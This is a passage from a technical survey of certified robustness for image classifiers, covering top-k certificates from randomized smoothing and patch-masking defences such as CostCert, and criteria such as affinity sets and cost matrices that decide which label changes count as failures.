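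4. For each t, find the radius at which the two sides of the equation meet. The left side falls and the right side rises as the radius grows, so a binary search finds the crossing. The program keeps the lower end of the final search interval, which makes the answer slightly too small rather than too large.
5. Return the largest of the k radii, or abstain if none is positive.

The bounds in step 2 use the Clopper–Pearson method, which works from the exact distribution of the vote count. The lower bound for l is set so that, if l's true probability were any smaller, a count at least as high as the observed one would be less likely than that bound's permitted chance of error. The Bonferroni correction sets this chance by dividing the total permitted chance of error, α, by the number of labels, so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.001 and ImageNet's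 1,000 labels, each bound has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

Suppose that l receives 30,000 of 100,000 votes and the labels closest to it receive 25,000 each, as in the second example above. The lower bound for l is then about 0.293 and the upper bound for each of the other labels is about 0.257, which reduces r from 0.093 to about 0.07. With the same proportions but only 1,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.24 and the upper bound about 0.32, and the procedure abstains.

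A simpler method, which doesn't need the Bonferroni correction, bounds only the probability of l and assumes that a rival could have all the remaining probability. Jia and colleagues found that it gives better results than separate bounds at large radii, where l has nearly all the votes, but worse results at small radii.

A second procedure outputs the top-k list itself. It tests whether each of the first k labels has significantly more votes than the next one down, and abstains if any of these tests fails. This is stricter than necessary for identifying the top-k set. If three labels had 45%, 45% and 10% of the votes, the top-2 set would be clear, but the procedure would abstain because the test between the first two labels would fail.

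### How much more the top 5 certifies

Jia and colleagues tested the method on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images. The table gives their ImageNet results at an l2 radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. The middle column gives the share of votes that is enough by itself for a certificate, calculated from the formula above.

| k | Sufficient share of votes | Certified top-k accuracy |
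|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 63% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 51% | 62.8% |

Moving from the top 1 to the top 5 therefore adds 16.2 percentage points to certified accuracy without retraining. On CIFAR-10, with the same settings, it rises from 45.2% for the top 1 to 58.8% for the top 2 and 67.2% for the top 3.

As the radius grows, the gaps between the curves for different k stay about as wide on ImageNet as they are without an attack, so a larger k still helps about as much. On CIFAR-10, the gaps are narrower than without an attack and keep shrinking as the radius grows, so a larger k helps less.

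More noise extends the radii but makes the images harder to classify. In the top-1 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. At radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 gave the best certified accuracy, 49%, so the σ = 0.5 that Jia and colleagues used was probably not the best choice for that radius. They found the same trade-off for the top 3. Larger images stay recognizable under more noise, which partly makes up for a fixed l2 radius being a weaker requirement for them.

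The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, the largest top-1 radius is 2.46σ for 1,000 samples, 3.20σ for 10,000, 3.81σ for 100,000 and 4.35σ for a million. Certified accuracy drops to zero at this limit. Cohen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 with σ = 0.5, but the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that noise level is 1.91, so the figure probably belongs to σ = 1. For the top 5, the simpler method of bounding the votes raises the limit by 0.97σ.

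Jia and colleagues give no results for different sample counts. They varied the confidence level and found that it made little difference, because the bounds widen only slowly as the permitted error shrinks.

### What kind of guarantee this is

Each certificate has a probability of up to α of being false, because the sampled votes may be unrepresentative. At α = 0.001, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops large networks with deterministic Lipschitz certificates, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing for security-critical uses.

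The correction to accuracy over a test set is small. Jia and colleagues give a formula that converts the reported accuracy into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. For 500 images, the number Cohen and colleagues used for ImageNet, a reported accuracy of 62.8% would give a lower bound of 61.8% with 99.9% confidence. Testing so few images adds more uncertainty than this correction, with a standard error of about two points.

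The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation, so a system that runs it once per image gets no protection. The system has to take a vote among noisy copies of every image. Prediction needs far fewer copies than certification. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to predict an ImageNet label from 100 copies and 110 seconds to certify one from 100,000. At that speed, certifying 500 images takes about 15 hours, and the full validation set would take about two months on one graphics card.

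The system abstains more often when it uses fewer copies. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of the ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force further abstentions without leaving the certified ball. Near the ball's edge, the top two labels may have almost equal probabilities, so sampling can't reliably show which is more probable. The certificate rules out a wrong answer from the ideal smoothed classifier, but the sampled version may still abstain.

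Rounding errors affect these proofs too. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) proposes a modified sampling procedure that stays sound despite these errors. Its two extra steps run once before certification, so they don't slow certification or reduce accuracy.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to avoid most of the sampling by estimating the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It describes the result as statistically sound, but a linear approximation can miss how a deep network behaves under large noise, so the guarantee deserves a closer check than one based on counted votes.

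### Better base classifiers since then

Top-1 results on ImageNet have improved greatly, mainly because researchers now remove the noise before classifying. An ordinary network does badly on noisy pictures, so they put a denoiser in front of it and treat the two together as the base classifier. The theorem still applies because it makes no assumptions about the base classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, with a ready-made classifier, and certified 71% top-1 accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which follows the same set-up, reports that the classifier alone is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

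However, the denoiser's estimate of the noise contains errors. Its output is the original image plus a multiple of that error, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images that the denoised pictures moved further from the originals as σ increased. They search for noise that produces the most misleading denoised pictures and train the classifier on those pictures. They report the best certified accuracy so far for l2 perturbations, including on ImageNet.

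The 71% top-1 figure is higher than the 62.8% that Jia and colleagues certified for the top 5. At this radius, better denoisers and classifiers have raised certified top-1 accuracy by 22 points from 49% in 2019, a larger gain than relaxing the criterion from top 1 to top 5 gave. The two improvements can be combined. The 2022 classifier's certified top-5 accuracy must be at least 71%, because a label that stays first also stays in the top 5. The top-k theorem would probably give a higher figure, and calculating it would require only the vote counts from the top-1 test.

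Nobody seems to have published that calculation, or any newer top-k results for l2 perturbations of ImageNet images. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reuses the Gaussian top-k certificate, but as a baseline for certifying robustness to attacks that change a limited number of pixels.

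## Top-k certificates against changed pixels and patches

Gaussian smoothing gives weak certificates against changes to a few pixels, because such changes can be very large in the l2 norm. An attacker who can give a pixel any colour can move each of its three values across the whole range, so changing r pixels can produce an l2 change of √(3r), or 3.87 for five pixels. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* uses noise levels up to σ = 1, at which 100,000 noisy copies can certify a top-1 prediction only up to an l2 change of 3.81, so no image could get a top-1 certificate against five changed pixels.

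A patch is a much larger change. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who can repaint one contiguous region anywhere in the picture, even over the main object, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. A patch of 23 by 23 pixels covers about 1% of a 224 by 224 photograph, but the change can have an l2 length of almost 40.

Both attackers can change pixel values by any amount, but only in a few places. The defences in this section rely on that limit.

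### Voting over masked copies

The defence makes many copies of the image and hides most of each copy, leaving a different part visible each time. A base classifier labels every copy, and the defence ranks the labels by number of votes. A copy that shows none of the changed pixels looks the same as it did before the attack, so its vote stays the same. The attacker can change only the votes of the other copies, however extreme the new pixel values are.

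Ordinary networks don't limit how many local predictions a patch can affect. ResNet-50 averages evidence from many local features, and each feature can depend on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the usual input image. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures with a patch covering 3% of the pixels, the share of wrong local predictions rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, but the final prediction was wrong for 99.9% of the pictures. They explain that the patch lies within the regions that most features depend on, and that it produces extreme values that dominate the average. Masking limits how many predictions the patch can affect, and counting votes stops any one prediction from dominating. PatchGuard can also limit the number of affected predictions by using a network whose features each depend on only a small region, such as 17 by 17 pixels.

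The small classifier has two inputs, so it allows two masked copies, one that keeps u and sets v to 0, and one that keeps v and sets u to 0. At the origin, both vote for t. An attacker who may change one input controls one vote and can give it to a or b. That produces a tie for first place, so there is no top-1 certificate. But t can't fall to third place, because a and b would both need a vote. In the original classifier, changing u alone can also put a first, but pushing t out of the top 2 requires changing both inputs.

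### Scattered pixels

For changes to a few scattered pixels, Levine and Feizi introduced randomized ablation in 2019. Each copy keeps e randomly chosen pixels out of d and replaces the rest with a fixed value or symbol. If the attacker changes r pixels, the share of copies that show at least one of them is

q = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e),

where C(d, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels out of d. On ImageNet, with e = 1,000, one changed pixel appears in 2.0% of the copies and five appear in 9.6%.

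Levine and Feizi certified only the first label. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness*, a 2020 preprint by Jia and co-workers, extends the method to top-k membership. Let pₗ be the share of votes for the label l, and let Sₜ again be the t weakest of its k strongest rivals, with a combined share of p(Sₜ). Then l stays in the top k after r changed pixels if

pₗ − q > min over t = 1, …, k of (p(Sₜ) + q) / t.

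In the worst case, every copy the attacker can affect had voted for l, so l loses q and the t rivals together gain q. The division by t comes from the same sharing argument as for Gaussian noise.

The rule is even simpler if we set t = k and assume nothing about how the other votes are divided. A label is then certain to stay in the top k if its share of the votes exceeds 1/(k + 1) + q. For five changed pixels on ImageNet, about 60% of the votes are enough to guarantee first place, and 35% are enough for the top 3. With Gaussian noise at σ = 1, the corresponding rule for the top 3 requires 99.9%.

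The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images from each collection. As with Gaussian noise, the program estimates the shares from 100,000 random copies, and each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. The last column shows results converted from l2 certificates for Gaussian noise, using the best of five noise levels.

| Images | Changed pixels | Share of copies in reach | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 3, Gaussian noise |
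|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 4.9% | 74.6% | 88.6% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 22.2% | 63.6% | 78.0% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 2.0% | 63.4% | 74.0% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 9.6% | 60.8% | 69.2% | 9.0% |

When five pixels change, certified accuracy is 14.4 points higher for the top 3 than for the top 1 on CIFAR-10, and 8.4 points higher on ImageNet. Accuracy falls more slowly on ImageNet as more pixels change, probably because each copy there shows only 2% of the pixels, compared with 5% on CIFAR-10. Bounding the votes for each other class separately, instead of assuming that one class has all the remaining votes, raised top-1 certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.6% to 60.8% for five changed pixels.

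"Almost tight" means that a better proof using only the vote shares could certify at most one more pixel, and none for k = 1. If the formula gives five pixels for a larger k, a better proof might reach six but not seven. The proof of this limit constructs a base classifier that has the same vote shares but for which l drops out of the top k, or ties with another label, after the larger change. The one-pixel gap remains because the construction needs groups of masked copies with exact shares of the total, and a finite set of copies can't always be divided that way.

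As with Gaussian noise, a particular network might keep the label in the top k after many more changes than the vote shares alone can prove.

Showing more pixels per copy makes the images easier to recognise but lets an attacker affect more of the copies. With 1,000 visible pixels on ImageNet, even a unanimous vote can certify first place against at most 34 changed pixels, and a place in the top 3 against at most 68. Zhou and colleagues write that they leave the method out of their patch experiments partly because it withstands at most five pixels. Its certified accuracy at five pixels is still far from zero, so five is not the actual limit, but the method is too weak against patches because one of 23 by 23 pixels would be at least partly visible in 99.998% of the copies.

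### The Panda example

Keeping the visible pixels together works better against a patch. In another scheme from Levine and Feizi, each copy shows one vertical strip of the image. Zhou and colleagues use strips 19 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and wrapping around at the edge. A patch m pixels wide then touches m + 18 of the 224 strips. The program classifies all 224 copies, so there is no sampling error and the certificate is deterministic. The number of strips touched doesn't depend on the patch's height, so the certificate also covers any change within m neighbouring columns, even one that runs the full height of the image.

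They explain their certification method, CostCert, with a smaller example. Of 17 masked copies of a picture of a panda, 9 vote for Panda, 4 for Dog and 4 for Cat. A patch can reach at most three copies. In the worst position, all three had voted for Panda, which leaves these votes out of the attacker's reach:

- Panda: 6
- Dog: 4
- Cat: 4

The older check, used in PatchGuard and a related defence called Clipped BagNet, compares Panda with one rival at a time. If either Dog or Cat receives the three votes, it has 7 and passes Panda. The check therefore counts both as possible rivals, although the same three votes cannot go to both. As a result, it can certify only that Panda stays in the top 3, which is no guarantee with three classes.

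CostCert calculates how many votes the attacker would need to push Panda to third place. Both Dog and Cat would have to reach 6, which takes 2 × 6 − (4 + 4) = 4 votes. Only three are available, so Panda stays in the top 2. First place is not guaranteed, because raising Dog alone to 6 takes two votes.

A patch in any other position would cover fewer Panda copies. That would leave Panda more votes and its rivals fewer, so the cost would be higher than 4.

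### The cost formula

For a given patch position, call the votes that the patch can't reach clean votes. Let N be the number of clean votes for the correct label y, and let h be the number of other labels with at least N clean votes. To push y out of the top k, the attacker must raise another k − h labels to at least N. The cheapest choice is the k − h labels with the most clean votes among those below N, so

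cost = (k − h) · N − (the sum of the clean votes of those k − h labels).

If, for every patch position, this number exceeds the number of votes the attacker can change, y stays in the top k. If h is already k or more, the check fails. Ties count against y.

A 32-pixel patch reaches 50 votes, which an attacker could distribute among ImageNet's 999 other labels in about 10⁸⁶ ways. The formula avoids searching through them because every vote uses the same amount of the attacker's budget, so the most efficient attack always raises the labels that are already closest to y. The program only has to sort the labels by their clean votes, once for each patch position.

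Zhou and colleagues present CostCert as the first defence of this kind to avoid both the double counting and the search, but its underlying argument is older. In the example, Dog and Cat can have at most 8 + 3 = 11 votes between them, so the weaker one has at most 5.5, less than Panda's 6. Jia and colleagues used this averaging rule for Gaussian noise, and for clean votes it always gives the same answer as the cost formula. The gain over PatchGuard comes from applying the rule to exact vote counts at each patch position.

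If the attacker could choose the label of every copy within reach, the check would be exact except for ties. This check certifies every image that the pairwise check certifies on the same classifier. For k = 1 the two checks are identical, because the attacker needs to raise only one rival.

### Results on ImageNet

The code for the top-k versions of PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet is not public, so Zhou and colleagues wrote their own. The table shows certified top-k accuracy for square patches of three widths. All the methods in it use the same base network, a Vision Transformer, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. PatchGuard also discards copies with suspiciously concentrated evidence for one label, while the plain pairwise check keeps them all.

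| Method | k | 23 pixels | 32 pixels | 39 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise check | 1 | 46.1% | 41.0% | 37.0% |
| PatchGuard | 1 | 48.1% | 43.5% | 40.0% |
| CostCert | 1 | 46.1% | 41.0% | 37.0% |
| Pairwise check | 5 | 58.5% | 52.1% | 47.2% |
| PatchGuard | 5 | 66.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| CostCert | 5 | 69.6% | 66.4% | 64.0% |

At a width of 39 pixels, moving from the top 1 to the top 5 adds 27 percentage points with CostCert but only about 10 with the plain pairwise check. A proof that counts the attacker's votes separately for each rival therefore loses more than half of the benefit of the weaker criterion.

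PatchGuard is ahead for k = 1 because it discards suspicious copies, but doing so also removes useful evidence. At 39 pixels, its top-5 accuracy on unaltered images is 84.4%, compared with 87.7% for the other two. CostCert could also run on a classifier that discards such copies, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.

The newer base network made at least as much difference as CostCert's new check. At 23 pixels, top-5 certified accuracy was 54.8% for the original PatchGuard, 66.5% for PatchGuard with a Vision Transformer, and 69.6% for CostCert. At 39 pixels, the newer network added 8.7 points and CostCert added another 5.7.

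The gap between the checks grows with the size of the patch. At a width of 96 pixels, about 18% of the image's area, neither PatchGuard nor the plain pairwise check certifies any ImageNet picture for a k below 1,000. Such a patch reaches 114 of the 224 copies. Even if all 224 originally vote for the correct label, that label keeps only 110 clean votes, while the pairwise check allows each of the 999 rivals 114. Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 pictures with such a unanimous vote. CostCert certifies all of them for the top 2, because raising two rivals to 110 would take 220 votes and the patch can change only 114.

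For this patch width, CostCert's reported certified accuracy ranges from 29.9% to 57.3% across k = 5 and k = 10 on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs. Certified accuracy cannot fall as k grows, so the often-quoted 57.3% is a top-10 figure, from the dataset where CostCert does best.

CostCert took 1,048 seconds to analyse the whole ImageNet validation set, or about 0.02 seconds per picture. That time evidently covers only the analysis of the votes. Before that, the network must classify 224 copies of each picture, or 11.2 million copies in all.

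### What a large k is worth

Zhou and colleagues use one picture of a marmot and increase the patch size. The table gives the smallest k for which each method certifies the correct label.

| Patch width | Pairwise check | PatchGuard | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 pixels | 1,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 80 pixels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 |

A top-11 certificate rules out 989 of the 1,000 possible ranks for "marmot", but an app that shows five labels could still drop that label from the screen. A top-k certificate helps only if k is no larger than the number of labels the user sees or the next program considers.

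The smallest certified k is also only an upper bound on the worst rank an attack could cause, and it can be far above that rank. At 48 pixels, the pairwise bound is 1,000, but CostCert proves that the label stays in the top 4 of the same voting classifier.

With CostCert, the smallest k on ImageNet is either at most 224 or exactly 1,000. It is at most 224 if the correct label keeps at least one clean vote wherever the patch is placed, because only labels with at least one vote can then rank above it or tie with it, and 224 copies can't vote for more than 224 labels. It is 1,000 if a single patch can reach every copy that votes for the correct label, because that label may then end up with no votes, tied with hundreds of others.

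These extreme values distort averages. For the new version of PatchGuard, the average smallest k is 199 at a patch width of 16 pixels because a minority of pictures have values at or near 1,000. The guarantee for a typical picture is much stronger, since even at 23 pixels the same method certifies two thirds of the pictures for the top 5. Certified accuracy at a few useful values of k is easier to interpret than the average.

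The number of classes also matters. For patches 35 pixels wide on the traffic signs, CostCert's certified accuracy rises from 30.1% for the top 1 to 66.8% for the top 5. But five labels are more than a tenth of the 43 sign classes, compared with half a percent of the classes in ImageNet.

### Images that may already carry a patch

All these experiments start from clean test images with known labels, but a deployed system receives images that someone may already have patched. Voting certificates still work, because the vote analysis applies to any label, correct or not. If the received image differs from the original by at most one patch, a label certified for the top k of the received image was also in the top k of the original.

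Other defences hide the patch instead of most of the image. They use a set of masks chosen so that, for any possible patch, at least one mask hides it completely, and they certify the label if it stays the same under every pair of masks. The classifier still sees most of the picture, so it loses little accuracy on unaltered images. But the proof requires all the masked copies to agree on one label, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that this approach can't certify top-k predictions.

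Earlier masking defences also can't certify an image after a successful attack, as Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert*. These defences require the label to be the same with and without masks, but the attacked image gets the false label when unmasked and the original label when a mask covers the patch. MRCert first checks whether the label stays the same under every pair of masks. If it doesn't, the method looks for one mask after which no two further masks can change the label, which suggests that the first mask has hidden the patch. On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, MRCert reaches a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched images, while the strongest earlier masking defence certifies none.

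MRCert guarantees only a single label. No newer top-k certificate seems to have appeared for patches or scattered pixels, so a system that needs both a ranked list and a guarantee still loses accuracy by classifying image fragments. CostCert's top-1 accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images is 70.3%.

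## Which label changes should count as failures

A certificate of local invariance guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same, which is useful only while the picture still shows the same thing. A change with a small norm can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a classifier that still outputs 3 is then locally invariant but wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example. In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier's label changes even though the picture still shows the same thing.

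Two of the small classifier's four test points are only 1.41 apart but have different true labels: the origin is t and (1, 1) is a. The classifier predicts t everywhere within 3 of the origin, so a certificate with that radius also guarantees a wrong answer at (1, 1).

### Digits that people read differently

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the length of the shortest change that gives x a different true label. Finding it requires human judgement, so the researchers showed people altered MNIST digits. For each digit, a program looked for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, then moved the digit towards that image within a set limit on the size of the change. It made 100 altered digits for the l0 norm and 100 for each of two l∞ radii.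 One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Success, by program | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| l∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

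These l∞ radii are very large. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every digit contains the same uniformly grey image, so no classifier could assign the correct label throughout every ball.

Researchers had certified a network at radius 0.4, proving that it kept the correct label throughout the ball for 87% of the test images. On the 100 digits that the program altered at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even on pictures that people now read as another digit.

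Networks with defences did worse than an undefended one. At a radius of 0.3, people gave new labels to 21 of the program's digits. The undefended network assigned the new label to seven of these, and a network adversarially trained at that radius assigned it to none. The sample is small, but the ordering was the same for the l0 digits and for those at 0.4.

### Choosing a smaller radius

The natural response is to certify only at radii below ε*(x). Every image in the ball then has the same true label as x, so the user wants a constant prediction.

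The radii commonly used for photographs are mostly well below the distances known to change the true label. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph into a pineapple with a change of l2 length 19, while a common radius to certify is 0.5. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which l∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, reliably misled human labellers. In a closer case, a change of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. All of these distances are upper bounds on ε*, since a more careful editor might need a smaller change. Patches are a harder case because a sticker can completely cover a small object, so no limit on its area guarantees that the true label stays the same.

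A smaller radius also leaves many harmless changes unprotected. Random noise of l2 length 19 hardly affects how the goldfinch looks, yet a certificate that covers it would also cover the pineapple. Changing the norm can't fully solve this. If some measure of distance always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, one could label any picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that constructing such a measure is as hard as classification itself.

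Training for robustness can also worsen a network's labels on changes larger than the training radius. Networks trained at l∞ radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it for networks trained at large radii. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method yet improved resistance to invariance-based examples while preserving resistance to ordinary adversarial examples.

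Top-k certificates cover larger input changes than top-1 certificates, so they are more likely to include a picture whose true label has changed. But they don't force an error there, because they only require the original label to be among the top k, and the new label can take one of the other k − 1 places. At (1, 1), for example, the small classifier ranks t first and a second, so its top-2 list contains both the old label and the new one.

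### False alarms from verifiers

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, call a verifier's counterexample a false positive if a domain expert would accept the network's new label for the altered picture. Experts can't look at thousands of pictures, so the study replaced them with an ensemble of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable if roughly 30% of the ensemble chose it.

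For one MNIST network at an l∞ radius of 0.03, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 695 images. The ensemble accepted the new label in 48 cases, or 6.9%. For one CIFAR-10 network, the ensemble accepted the new label in 12 of 615 cases, or 1.95%. The paper gives these percentages as its overall rates, but the totals across all the networks in its tables are 5.7% on MNIST and 3.4% on CIFAR-10.

The researchers then checked the same two networks' counterexamples by eye. On MNIST they found 79 false positives, or 11.4% (the paper reports 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts). The ensemble had caught only 35 of the 79, and had also accepted 13 labels that the researchers rejected. One likely reason is that a perturbation that fools one network often fools others trained on the same data. On CIFAR-10, the manual false-positive rate was 5.7%.

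A change of 0.03 per pixel is too small to turn one digit into another. These false positives come mostly from original images that were already ambiguous, such as a 0 with a tail that makes it look like a 6. Afzal and colleagues therefore propose a looser property, in which the ensemble lists the acceptable labels for the original image and the network must predict one of them for every image in the ball.

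With this property, the share of false positives on the MNIST network fell to 3.2%. The number of images that the verifier could certify rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. For nearly all the other images, the verifier found a counterexample with a label outside the ensemble's list. On this network, then, ambiguity explains only a small part of the lack of robustness.

### Pictures with several right answers

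Ambiguity is much more common in ImageNet. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, using trained annotators and suggestions from AI models. A third of the images have more than one correct label. About 12% have a wrong original label, including the 3.8% that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One picture originally labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a window shade, a T-shirt and a hooded sweatshirt, all of which are ImageNet classes.

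Earlier studies found that between 11.0% and 21.6% of images had multiple labels. The figure depends on how thoroughly annotators search each image. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, then restricted the task to objects that stand out, because people were labelling things only a few dozen pixels in size.

Some classes also overlap in meaning or appearance. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes, but the relabelling team treats them as equivalent. Only an expert can reliably tell the Saharan horned viper from the sidewinder, and the annotators had to trace one snake photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah to correct its label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) mentions groups of duplicate images in which each copy has a different label. No classifier can match all the labels in such a group, even without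 any perturbation.

If a picture shows a desk with a mouse on it, a switch from "desk" to "computer mouse" is a failure under ordinary local invariance, even though both labels are correct. A good classifier may give both labels high scores, so the margin between them is small and so is the certified radius.

EuroSAT's highway pictures often also contain fields or houses. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, the standard GloRo network rejected 39% of them, and the relaxed network certified 72% of those rejected pictures. About 28% of all highway pictures therefore gained a certificate, and about 11% got none from either network. The 72% includes any certified label sets that leave out "highway", so it measures stability, not correctness.

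Many river pictures also received a label set that included "highway", probably because a river and a road can look alike at 64 by 64 pixels.

### The trouble with counting

A top-k criterion allows the same number of labels for every picture, whichever labels they are. The desk picture has eight correct labels, more than a top-5 list can hold. Most ImageNet pictures have only one correct label, so the other four places in the list can go to wrong labels.

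At (−2.5, 0), the small classifier receives a relaxed top-2 certificate for the set {t, a} at ε = 1, although an attacker can switch the prediction from t to a. Few users will mind that switch if t and a are two breeds of terrier, but if t is "malignant" and a is "benign", the certificate allows the change that a doctor most needs to rule out. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* about self-driving cars, where mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable but mistaking a tree for another car is not.

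Several criteria let the user specify which confusions are acceptable. They group labels, assign a penalty to each error, or measure how much two labels differ in meaning.

### Affinity sets

An affinity set is a group of labels that the user is willing to see confused with one another. Affinity robustness, which Leino and Fredrikson introduced together with RTK, requires that for some k and some affinity set S,

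Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x)  and  Fᵏ(x) ⊆ S,  for every x′ within ε of x.

The top-k set must stay the same, as in RTK, and must also fit inside one of the permitted groups, called affinity sets. The printed formula again lets k vary from point to point, but the certificate uses a single k. Each label normally belongs to at least one affinity set, so an invariant top prediction is enough to satisfy the property. The property therefore falls between ordinary invariance and RTK in strictness, with K equal to the size of the largest affinity set.

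The certificate needs only one change to the RTK method. The network still computes the margins mᵏ(x), but takes the maximum only over those k whose top-k set fits inside an affinity set. At (−2.5, 0) with ε = 1, m¹ is −0.5 and m² is 2.09. If the affinity sets are {t, a} and {b}, the network certifies {t, a}. If they are {t} and {a, b}, it can use only m¹, which is negative, so it abstains.

The table compares affinity networks with the ordinary and relaxed GloRo networks at an l2 radius of 0.141. An image counts toward VRA if its certified set contains the true label.

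| Images | Tolerated confusions | VRA | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | none | 0.749 | 0.204 |
| EuroSAT | any class with highway and river | 0.798 | 0.170 |
| EuroSAT | the same, plus the two crop classes | 0.819 | 0.151 |
| EuroSAT | any three labels | 0.908 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 0.281 | 0.640 |
| CIFAR-100 | labels in the same superclass | 0.323 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-100 | any five labels | 0.360 | 0.562 |

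The wider EuroSAT sets recover 44% of the gain from full relaxation while allowing far fewer combinations. However, Leino and Fredrikson chose these sets after seeing which pictures the ordinary network rejected. Tolerating the errors that are hardest for a network to avoid is bound to raise its score, and it doesn't show that those errors are harmless. With these sets, changing a label from forest to highway doesn't count as a failure. The affinity networks on EuroSAT also used a different loss function in training from the other two networks.

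The grouping in CIFAR-100 is more independent because the dataset's creators had already sorted its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five, such as "small mammals". Tolerating confusion within a superclass gives just over half the improvement of tolerating any five labels.

The relaxed top-5 network partly followed these superclasses without having been trained on them. For 78% of the images it certified, the certified set lay within one superclass, but this includes sets with only one label, which always do. By the figures given earlier, about 80% of the certified images had an invariant top label and only 24% had more than one invariant set, so at least 56% had a single-label set and nothing larger. If the 78% refers to the largest set for each image, no more than about half of the sets with several labels stayed within a superclass. This is still far above chance, since a randomly chosen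 second label would share the first one's superclass only 4% of the time.

Training with the superclasses helped further. The affinity network could certify 34% of the images on which the top-5 network's set crossed a superclass boundary.

Affinity sets may overlap, which suits labels that form a scale. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, takes flight data rather than images and gives one of five instructions, from "hard left" to "hard right". Leino and Fredrikson made each pair of neighbouring instructions an affinity set, so "left" may change to "hard left" but not to "right". On synthetic data, their network rejected 19.5% of the inputs and certified whole batches in milliseconds. An earlier formal method took an average of 7.6 hours per certified input.

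### Cost matrices

Affinity sets treat a confusion the same way in both directions, but calling a malignant tumour benign is usually much worse than the reverse. A cost matrix can express this difference. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) let the user set a cost C(j, i) for each change from a true class j to a predicted class i, with zero for changes that don't matter. An image of class j is certified if the margin of j over every class i with non-zero C(j, i) stays positive throughout the ball. This requires only some of the lower bounds used in an ordinary proof.

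In the small classifier, suppose that t is the correct label at the origin and that only a change to b counts as a failure. The certified radius then rises from 3 to 4, because label a is no longer a rival.

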